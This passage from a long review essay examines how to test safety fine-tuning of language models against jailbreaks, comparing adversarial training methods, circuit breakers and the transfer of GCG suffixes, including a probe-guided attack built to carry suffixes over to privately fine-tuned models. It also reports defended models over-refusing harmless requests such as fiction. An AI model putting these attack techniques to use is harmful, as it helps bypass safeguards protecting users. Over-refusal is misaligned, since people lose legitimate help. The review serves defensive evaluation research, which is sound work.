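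| With the defence | Designers' adaptive attack | About 57% |
| With the defence | Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack | 43.9% |

The defence seemed to add 21 points against an attacker unaware of it and more than 14 against its designers' own attack, but it added 1.4 against a better attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The designers had run several attacks that each failed and averaged the resulting images, and the averaged image usually failed too. The better attack included the random blending in every step of the search.

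Tramèr and colleagues found a subtler mistake in the testing of a defence whose designers, they wrote, "seemed to have done everything right". The defence used a separate detector for each class of image to reject altered pictures. An attacker has to make the classifier give a wrong label and then fool the detector for that label. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels, which wasted most of the small change it was allowed to make. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

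GCG is open to the same kind of mistake, because it optimises for an affirmative opening, which is also only a proxy for success. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. This view therefore requires more than running GCG with default settings on the edited model.

### A comparison from speech recognition

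A recent study of speech recognition measured how much of a defence's advantage remains when the attacker is better informed. The study doesn't concern refusal, but its setup is similar. Organisations often privately fine-tune a public speech model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, for their own language. An attacker can use the public model to compute faint noise that ruins a transcript, then play the same noisy recording to the private model.

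In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Replayed noise raised this rate from 16.4% to 92.6% on models with ordinary fine-tuning. Their defence, also called TransferBreaker, trains the private model on noise computed against the public model and on noise computed from both models' gradients together. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training, which uses noise computed against the private model alone.

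| Model used to prepare the noise | Settings averaged | TransferBreaker | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 12 | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| Public model, only the settings in the next row | 6 | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| A copy that the attacker trained | 6 | 43.1% | 45.0% |
| The private model itself | 4 | 57.8% | 57.6% |

(A setting is one speech model in one language. The averages in the second and fourth rows come from the paper's individual results.)

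In the third row, the attacker knows how TransferBreaker works and uses the same procedure on other recordings to train a copy of the private model. This attack is adaptive but not direct, because the attacker has no access to the private model. The headline comparison is between a 15-point lead under transfer and a lead of about 2 points under the adaptive attack, but the first figure covers twelve settings and the second only six. On the same six settings, the lead shrinks from nearly 14 points to about 2. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, so the remaining 2 points may be due to chance. The lead disappears when the attacker has the private model itself.

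TransferBreaker is still worth having. An attacker with full access to it does less damage than replayed noise does to a model with no defence. The transfer test was misleading only about how much better TransferBreaker is than the older method. Someone choosing between two kinds of safety fine-tuning by replaying old suffixes could make the same mistake, though we can't estimate its size from transcription errors.

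### Stating what the attacker can do

If robustness means that no attack can succeed, perhaps no language model is robust, and the standard can't distinguish good defences from bad ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

Security researchers deal with this by limiting the claim. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to publish a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attack counts against the defence only if it stays within those limits. A defence claimed to withstand pixel changes up to a certain size has not failed when somebody breaks it with larger ones, although users may still want to know about the attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that without stated limits, a claim of robustness is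 either impossible or trivial to refute.

For refusal, a developer might claim that an attacker who has the weights, adds at most 20 tokens and runs 500 steps of GCG will get harmful answers to no more than half of a given list of requests. Other people can then try to disprove the claim, and if serious attempts fail, it becomes more credible, though never certain. In the invented example, the 45% figure supports such a claim and the 5% figure does not.

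Developers can't set the limits wherever they like. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designers may keep something secret, such as a cryptographic key, but it should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. A language model's weights are hard to replace because the model has to be trained again. The method of fine-tuning should count as public in any case, because knowing it can help an attacker considerably. In the four speech settings where Nafez and colleagues tried every level of access, an attacker who knew only the training method closed nearly 60% of the gap between the damage done by replayed noise and the damage done with full access.

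The attack also needs a realistic amount of compute. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 search steps but not 1,000, so Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until success stops rising. Tramèr and colleagues similarly doubled the steps and used ten random restarts before they stopped attacking the detector defence, which lowered its accuracy by only one more point.

Limits of this kind suit images better than text. A small enough change to an image's pixels doesn't change what the image shows, so the limit has a natural meaning. A limit of 20 tokens excludes most jailbreaks that people write, which can be several paragraphs long. A model could satisfy the 20-token claim and still comply with a jailbreak prompt from social media. Failing the narrow test is more informative than passing it, because any attack that works within 20 tokens is also available to an attacker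 with fewer restrictions.

Some defences have also met this standard in practice. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from a single 2018 conference, broke six completely and one partly, and found that the published claims for adversarial training held up. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier with the usual gradient search, which left it 47% accurate. They then tried a search that uses no gradients, in case the training had merely hidden them. The second search left the classifier 51% accurate and fooled it on only 0.2% of images where the first had failed.

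## The view that fine-tuning works when attacks are part of the training

Adversarial training was one of the few image defences that survived direct attack, and many designers of safety fine-tuning want to repeat that success with language models. They accept that resisting replayed suffixes proves little about robustness, and that most fine-tuned models fail when a new search is run against them. They attribute these failures to how developers train refusal. Ordinary refusal training uses plainly worded requests, so the model is never trained on prompts optimised to bypass refusal.

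Good evidence supports this diagnosis. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) gave three chat models ordinary refusal training on 5,000 harmful requests mixed with 5,000 harmless ones. The training cut Gemma-7B's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 29% to 5%, but GCG's success rate fell only from 61% to 55%. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate was 27% before the training and 28% after.

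In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained models using the same loss, with and without attacks. GCG's success rate on the small model Gemma-2B fell from 70% to 17.5% after training with attacks, but fell by 2.5 points, or one request out of 40, after training without them.

By contrast, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B to refuse without using any attacks, and GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9%, though PAIR's rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. Their training also made harmful answers less probable, whereas Yu and colleagues only made refusals more probable, so this difference may explain some of the benefit that people credit to training on attacks. But the loss that Xhonneux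 and colleagues used also makes harmful answers less probable, and it had almost no benefit without attacks.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, which language-model researchers took over from image classification:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is the answer the model should give, a refusal. The attacker makes a change $\delta$ to the request, chosen from a set $T(x)$ of permitted changes. $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is unlikely to answer $y$. The inner maximum is the loss under the permitted change that does most to prevent a refusal. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum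 is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the average as low as possible. After the weights change, a different attack may work best, so the attacker searches again. Fine-tuning on a fixed list of jailbreaks omits this repeated search.

If the inner search always found the true maximum and training then drove the loss close to zero, none of the changes in $T(x)$ would work on the training requests. A real search finds only a fairly good attack, so the model learns to resist the attacks that this search tends to find. The objective also doesn't cover changes outside $T(x)$.

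For language models, researchers usually adapt the objective. The attacker wants a particular harmful answer $\hat y$, so the inner search looks for the change $\hat\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most probable. The training loss then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\hat\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\hat\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}.$$

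The "toward" term makes the refusal more probable under attack, and the "away" term makes the harmful answer less probable. The utility term trains on ordinary requests $x_u$ with helpful answers $y_u$, because otherwise the model can satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything. The attacker and the trainer no longer optimise exactly the same quantity, so this is only loosely a min-max problem.

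This objective is hard to train on because it requires a new search at every training step, and GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to find one suffix for a model with seven billion parameters. Each method below reduces the computation this search needs in a different way, and that choice determines what $T(x)$ contains. The first four methods, and circuit breakers after them, date from 2024, and their results come from models that developers have long since replaced.

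### Suffix tokens

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in the HarmBench paper, uses GCG as the attacker. To save time, they kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with their suffixes. At each of 500 training steps, they drew eight of these, improved the suffixes with five steps of GCG on the current weights, and then updated the weights. Each suffix stays in the pool, so it can improve further each time they draw it. Every 50 updates, they reset a fifth of the suffixes to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

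They fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had made from the same base without safety training. Each figure below covers 400 requests. TAP is a variant of PAIR that tries several lines of rewriting at once, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | Model used to prepare the prompts | ASR on Zephyr 7B | ASR on R2D2 |
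|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | The tested model | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, replayed | Other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | The tested model | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | The tested model | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | The tested model | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP, replayed | GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% |

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by 64 points, but PAIR's by only 11 and TAP's by only 6. Training on thousands of optimised suffixes taught the model little about harmful requests disguised in ordinary prose. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is smaller for attacks unlike GCG and suggest training on several kinds of attack.

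Even the 5.5% makes R2D2 look more robust than it is. With no attack, the model gave harmful answers to 14.2% of the same 400 requests. Among the 100 requests that came with a supporting document or other context, asking without an attack worked 48% of the time and GCG worked 21% of the time, so adding the suffix made harmful answers less common. The most likely explanation is that R2D2 had learned to treat a string of nonsense as a reason to refuse, which would also explain why replayed suffixes never worked. A developer who tested this model only with old suffixes would mostly be measuring how well it recognises suffixes.

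R2D2 also refused many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 in the curt, imperative style of HarmBench. Zephyr answered all of them and R2D2 answered 42.5%. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite phrasing also made it more likely to answer harmful requests. The usual knowledge benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they are run without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message. Without the template, R2D2 scored about as well as Zephyr.

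### Input embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an embedding-space attack. The attacker may shift the vector of every token in the request by up to a fixed distance $\epsilon$, and follows the gradient for ten steps:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. One attack takes 20 passes through the model, where the shortened GCG search in R2D2 takes about 2,570. The method is a bet that a model which resists shifted vectors will also resist actual prompts.

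The training lowered GCG's success rate on all five models tested. The main version, continuous adversarial training (CAT), cut it from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B and from 25% to 5% on Phi-3-Mini. On Phi-3-Mini, the success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, which uses token probabilities as a guide, also fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers ran the attacks on the fine-tuned models, but with only 40 requests.

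Results against PAIR were more mixed. Its success rate fell from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr-7B, but only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B, and it stayed at 40% on Phi-3-Mini. A variant called CAPO, which adds the embedding attack to a preference loss, reduced the success rates of both GCG and PAIR on Phi-3-Mini to 0%. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of harmless requests before training, 90% after CAPO and 65% after CAT.

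Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between how well a model resists embedding attacks and how well it resists GCG. They propose using embedding attacks, which take less compute, as a proxy for GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they had only four data points.

### Internal activations

In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Activations represent the text more abstractly than the input vectors do. Sheshadri and colleagues let the attacker alter the activations at four layers, within a size limit, to make a specific harmful answer likely, and trained the model to refuse anyway. They hoped this would weaken whatever produces the harmful answer, whereas training on prompts might only block some of the ways of eliciting it.

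They combined these attacks with embedding attacks and refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%, and of prefilled replies from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Refusal training alone had already cut GCG's success rate to 3.9% but had raised PAIR's, so the inner attacks added more against PAIR. The researchers also attacked the model by hand and found prompting strategies that still worked.

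Yu and colleagues did away with the search altogether. Their refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) builds on a discovery by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. To find it at layer $l$, one subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

$$\mathbf r^{(l)}=\bar{\mathbf h}^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

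Yu and colleagues examined successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. All four shifted the model's activations against this direction, so the activations for a harmful request became more like those for a harmless one. When the researchers restored the missing component, nearly all the attacks failed. If every attack has this effect, training can produce it directly. During training, ReFAT removes the component along $\mathbf r$ for a random share of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse without it. It recomputes the direction every four steps because the direction changes as the model trains.

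The Mistral-7B experiments compare several methods by running three attacks on each edited model. The first two are GCG and PAIR. In the third, the attacker deletes the refusal direction while the model is running, which requires the weights. The experiments also use harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of questions that look dangerous but aren't.

| Training | Forward passes, relative to ordinary training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction deleted | Harmless requests answered |
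|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 11 | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |

All three kinds of adversarial training did far better than ordinary refusal training against GCG. ReFAT was also a real improvement against PAIR, but R2D2 and CAT were not, except that CAT roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. If all the methods used the same training data, the last column makes them look somewhat better than they are, because Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest questions and tested on another 100.

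ReFAT's remaining failures also fit the general pattern. Some GCG suffixes still worked by pushing the model into another language or slang, and the researchers had computed the refusal direction from standard English instructions. Other researchers have not confirmed ReFAT's results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a newer defence with CAT and latent adversarial training, leaves ReFAT out because it has no official code and its results could not be reliably reproduced.

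### Circuit breakers, which need no attacker

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a model doesn't have to be trained against attacks to resist them. They say there are endless ways to elicit a harmful answer, but the model must pass through similar internal states to write it, so their method scrambles those states.

The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs it alongside the one being edited. On harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the two losses are

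$$\mathcal L_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_{\text{edit}}(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_r=\big\lVert \mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\text{edit}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2,$$

where rep stands for the activations at chosen layers. The first loss falls as the edited model's activations on harmful text turn away from the original's, and reaches zero when they are at right angles. (ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so there is no reward for going further.) The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with the two balanced. If an attacker gets the edited model to begin a harmful answer, its activations should derail and the text should turn into a refusal or gibberish.

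On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%, prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, and that of an embedding-space attack from 80.4% to 9.6%. The team optimised GCG, PAIR and the embedding attack on the edited model. They also replayed TAP prompts prepared on GPT-4, and the success rate of those prompts fell from 17.4% to 2.1%. Refusals on a sample of real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. In the same tests, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time, and R2D2 again answered more harmful requests when asked plainly (16.5%) than under GCG (7.8%).

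These figures are better than those of most of the adversarially trained models, even though the method never runs an attack during training. They count against the stricter form of this view, that a model can learn to resist an optimiser only by training against one. However, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported 100% attack success with a modified embedding-space attack.

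### Whole prompts from a trained attacker

Since R2D2's weakness was prompts in ordinary language, an obvious next step is to train against a model that writes them. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used a 14-billion-parameter model as the attacker and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the defender. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks. It learned by reinforcement learning, writing eight versions of each harmful request and shifting towards those that scored best. The score is a product,

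$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}},$$

where the first factor measures whether the defender gave a specific and convincing answer and the second whether that answer still served the original request. With a sum, the attacker could have earned points by asking for something harmless. With a product, it gets nothing unless both factors are above zero.

The researchers collected about 800 successful rewrites and trained the defender on them in two stages. After the first, reinforcement learning, it refused 48% of the rewrites. For the second, they sampled many replies from this model, kept its best refusals, and fine-tuned on those and an equal number of ordinary helpful answers.

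They tested the defender on 200 requests with five attacks not used in its training. They also repeated the whole procedure with PAIR prompts in place of the attacker's rewrites. The scores below run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer, and each is an average over the paper's two datasets.

| Attack on the edited model | No extra training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
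|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The middle column shows the same pattern as R2D2, with a different attack. Training on PAIR prompts protected against PAIR but barely affected the scores for the other attacks, even TAP, which works in much the same way. Training on the CHASE rewrites gave broader protection, roughly halving the scores for TAP, AutoDAN and PAP. Markasserithodi and colleagues think this is because the attacker, with no templates to copy, found the basic tricks (fiction, role play, hypothetical scenarios) that many attacks share.

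PAIR remained the edited model's weak spot, but replaying stored prompts did not reveal this. On the PAIR and GCG prompts stored in JailbreakBench, the model had an ASR of 0%. When the researchers ran PAIR afresh on JailbreakBench requests, so that the attack could react to refusals, the model refused only 11% of the time, the same as before the training. Its answers were somewhat less useful, scoring 0.57, down from 0.71. The two tests used different judges, but no plausible judge error could explain a gap this large. The paper reports only the replayed result for GCG, so it provides no evidence about a white-box search on the edited model.

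Two more rounds of attack and defence lowered the mean score from 0.27 to 0.16 and then 0.12, and lowered PAIR's mean score to 0.25. The attacker got past outright refusal more often each time (51%, 62%, then 76%), but the answers it obtained became vaguer.

The training also made the defender less helpful. After the first round, it still answered all 100 everyday requests, but only 44.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest and just 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The researchers defend the refusals about fiction because most jailbreaks in circulation use fictional framing, but these refusals would probably still be a problem for people who write fiction. They report these results for the first round only, so it is unknown how much helpfulness the defender lost in reaching its better scores in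 the third round.

Other groups train the attacker and the defender at the same time. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model acts as both, and its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for two separate models, because a single model trained for opposing goals can settle on a useless compromise, such as refusing to write attacks when it is the attacker.

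### How far protection spreads from one attack to another

R2D2 and CHASE suggest that protection spreads to attacks that resemble the ones in training. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Zephyr-7B. Before any defence, the suffix attack GCG succeeded 85% of the time and the persuasion attack PAP 87.5%. R2D2, trained on suffixes, brought GCG to 0% but left PAP at 65%. A version trained on persuasive rewordings brought PAP to 2.5% but left GCG at 55%. That version also did well against PAIR and TAP, which also reword requests and succeeded 15% and 5% of the time.

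If protection is this local, the remedy is to enlarge $T(x)$. MixAT rewords each request, then applies an embedding attack to the result. Dékány and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of their attacks worked on it, a strict standard that security researchers recommend. By this count, the ASR was 77.5% for R2D2, 70% for CAT and 15% for MixAT. Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training lowered its ASR to 7.5%. But MixAT also reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered from 98.8% to 74%, and adding the suffixes reduced it further to 56.4%. Llama-3-8B answered 40% of these questions after MixAT training.

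Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 only 7.5% of the time, far below the 48% that Mazeika and colleagues measured and the 59.9% that Zou and colleagues measured. PAIR's success depends on the model that writes its prompts and the number of tries it gets, so the low figure probably reflects a weaker attacker. Any low PAIR score may have the same explanation, including those that designers report for their own defences.

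*AttentionSwitch* (2026) challenges the idea that the choice of training attack matters much. It describes a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) to strengthen or weaken. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on those plus handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Both versions refused about 10% of the requests in an over-refusal test. These results would count strongly against the adversarial-training view if the attacks were optimised against the defended model, but much less if they were prepared beforehand.

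The most demanding recent test uses a new attacker trained for each defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) studies a method that teaches a model to process a disguised harmful request as it would the plain one. Fixed jailbreak templates succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time before this training and 4.5% after it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning on 15 requests and tested on 85 others succeeded 94% of the time against the original model and 1% against the model given consistency training.

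That is a direct attack on the edited model, and it mostly failed. But reinforcement learning needs some early successes to learn from, and an attacker that starts from scratch against a model that refuses almost everything may never get any. Markasserithodi and colleagues had the same problem when training their defender, because the algorithm can't learn from attempts that all score the same. A harder test would be to continue training the attacker that had already reached 94% on the original model, this time against the edited one.

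## How far attacks found on the original model carry over to the fine-tuned one

When a suffix worked on the original model but fails on the fine-tuned one, the training may have made the model harder to attack. But the suffix may also have relied on details of the old weights that any further training would disturb, or it may have barely worked to begin with. Disagreements about transfer tests are largely about which explanation to believe. When Meade and colleagues replayed strings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ones that had no effect came from other chat models. It is more relevant to test a fine-tuned model with strings found on the original model it was trained from.

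### Suffixes from the parent model

Companies often download a released chat model and fine-tune it for their own product. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether prompts an attacker prepared on the released model would work against the private versions. They took eight chat models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters that already refused harmful requests, and fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. For 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG on the released model, with the usual 20 tokens and 500 steps, and sent the resulting prompts to the fine-tuned versions. The attacker got no feedback from those versions.

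Each figure below is an average over a model's five fine-tuned versions. The probe-guided attack is one that Tan and colleagues designed to transfer.

| Released model | GCG, replayed from that model | GCG, replayed from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B | GCG, run on the fine-tuned versions | Probe-guided attack, replayed from that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.4% | 40.2% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
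| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 9.4% | 0.6% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 1.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 17.2% | 19.0% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 17.8% | 9.0% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.0% | 2.8% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 39.6% | 21.8% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

GCG prompts optimized on the parent model succeeded 21.9% of the time on average, about 28 points below the 49.8% for GCG run directly on the fine-tuned model. Prompts optimized jointly on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna did worse when neither was the parent, averaging 9.2% across those seven rows, compared with 21.5% for prompts from the parent, though DeepSeek is an exception. In the Llama-2-7B-Chat row, where the pair includes the parent, the joint prompts succeeded 40.2% of the time, compared with 24.4% for prompts from the parent alone.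 A suffix that has to work on two models at once probably depends less on the quirks of either.

The figures for replayed prompts understate how often a suffix that works on the original model also works on the fine-tuned one. Tan and colleagues count a success only if the prompt broke both models, but they divide by all 100 requests, including those for which the search never found a working suffix. For example, if GCG had broken Llama-2-7B-Chat on half of the requests, 24.4% would mean that about half of the working suffixes also broke the fine-tuned model.

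None of this fine-tuning was for safety, so the experiment can't show how suffixes fare after safety fine-tuning. The training made a single pass over each dataset, and the models refused nearly all plain requests both before and after it. The results do provide a baseline that most transfer tests lack. Nearly four in five replays failed on these models even though their developers had added no safety training, while a direct search still broke about half of the requests. If old suffixes fail at that rate after safety fine-tuning, the rate alone doesn't show that the safety data made the difference, because fine-tuning on school mathematics can produce the same result. Developers could control for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the original on the same amount of harmless data and replaying the suffixes on both copies.

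### Predicting which suffixes survive

Tan and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could predict from the released model alone which suffixes will still work after fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether a prompt that breaks the released model also breaks a fine-tuned version. An attacker can't check this on a private model, but can fine-tune a few stand-ins on other data and use those to label the prompts. Tan and colleagues trained the probe on labels from four of five fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on the fifth. From about the fifteenth layer onward, the probe was right about 75% of the time, even when the fifth version was fine-tuned on mathematics and the other four were not.

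The probe-guided attack uses these probes to steer the search. Write $h(x)$ for the released model's activations on the plain request, $h(x\,\Vert\,s)$ for its activations with the suffix added, and $u_m$ for the direction that the probe from stand-in $m$ associates with transfer. The search looks for a suffix that makes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[h(x\,\Vert\,s)-h(x)\big]^{\top}u_m$$

large, while a second term of the same form keeps the prompt effective on the released model. The resulting prompts succeeded 75.9% of the time on average, more than three times the rate for replayed GCG. They also beat direct GCG on all eight families.

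The check that Carlini and colleagues recommend implies that the direct GCG search missed many working attacks. Its 49.8% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how vulnerable these models are, and the 28-point transfer gap is only the difference between the success rates of two weak attacks.

The probes account for only part of the improvement. The attack evolves its prompts by randomly editing a pool of starting suffixes. With a gradient-based search instead, the success rate on the Llama-2-7B-Chat family fell from 69.6% to 56.6%, still more than double the 24.4% for replayed GCG. SCAV, an older attack that also steers activations but doesn't use information about transfer, averaged 50.0% over the eight families when replayed. As a rough estimate, half of the improvement over GCG comes from steering activations at all, and the other half from steering them towards transfer.

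Tan and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to safety fine-tuning. They added examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data for four of the families, and the probe-guided attack's average success rate fell from 75.4% to 65.4%. With circuit breakers it fell to about 59%. On Llama-3-8B, the replayed prompts still broke the circuit-breaker versions 61.6% of the time, although the method's designers had measured only 2.5% for GCG run directly on their own version of that model. The two teams trained their models differently and used different attacks, so the results don't contradict each other outright, but they make it hard to assume that the 2.5% holds for circuit breakers in general.

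Transfer can also fall without any training in refusal. Before fine-tuning, PGP-Guard, a defence from the same paper, secretly reorders the model's internal units and rescales its attention weights in ways that cancel out. The altered model gives the same output as the original for every input, so the same prompts break it. Yet after ordinary task fine-tuning, the probe-guided attack's success rate was only 18–31%, down from 67–89%. The reordering alone should make no difference, because training treats the units the same way regardless of their order. The rescaling is the likelier cause, because it changes how far each weight effectively moves during training. Tan and colleagues say that an attacker with the protected weights could work out an approximate reversal. PGP-Guard can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, but a low transfer rate achieved this way doesn't show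 that the model has become better at refusing.

### What a suffix has to do to carry over

A larger statistical study suggests a cause. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four chat models, changing only the random seed. They then tested each model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests each suffix had not been optimised for. Most of their data therefore concern transfer between requests on the same model, though they also tested transfer between two models.

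Their analysis builds on the refusal direction, which ReFAT removes during training. If $\mathbf v$ is that direction and $\mathbf a$ stands for the activations at the end of the prompt, the push of a suffix $s$ on a request $x$ is

$$\Delta^{\text{push}}=\langle \mathbf a(x),\mathbf v\rangle-\langle \mathbf a(x\,\Vert\,s),\mathbf v\rangle .$$

A suffix with a large push makes the request look much less like something to refuse. Taken alone, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. When Ball and colleagues considered several properties together, push was the strongest predictor in three of the four models. In Vicuna, the request's activation of the refusal direction without a suffix was a stronger predictor than push. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in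 every model.

These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The share of suffix-request pairs that worked rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, though heavier weights on the reward brought it below 1.4%. So push does affect transfer, but maximising it doesn't reliably produce a suffix that works everywhere.

If an attack's success depends on how hard its suffix pushes against the refusal direction, safety fine-tuning could stop an old suffix simply by moving that direction, which does shift during ReFAT training. The old suffix may push only weakly against the new direction, and a fresh search could find another that pushes hard. This is an inference, since Ball and colleagues did not compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

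Attack suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama. Transfer tests of safety fine-tuning normally go in the less favourable direction, from a model that is easier to break to one that is harder. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is another reason to expect low transfer rates even when the harder model still has many weaknesses.

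GCG's objective also hurts transfer. GCG optimizes for one particular opening sentence, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that this imposes two unnecessary constraints. First, the model may naturally begin a harmful answer in other words, so the search has to force an unnatural phrase. Second, the loss counts every target token equally, including formatting near the end, where models differ. Llama 3, for instance, tends to put its step headings in bold, while Llama 2 doesn't. A suffix that meets these constraints on one model is partly fitted to that model's writing style.

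Their version includes an instruction in the prompt for how the reply should begin and computes the loss on only the first few tokens. They used 20 questions to prepare attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the attacks on 200 other questions. The average success rate on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

| Target | Ordinary GCG, replayed | Both demands removed, replayed |
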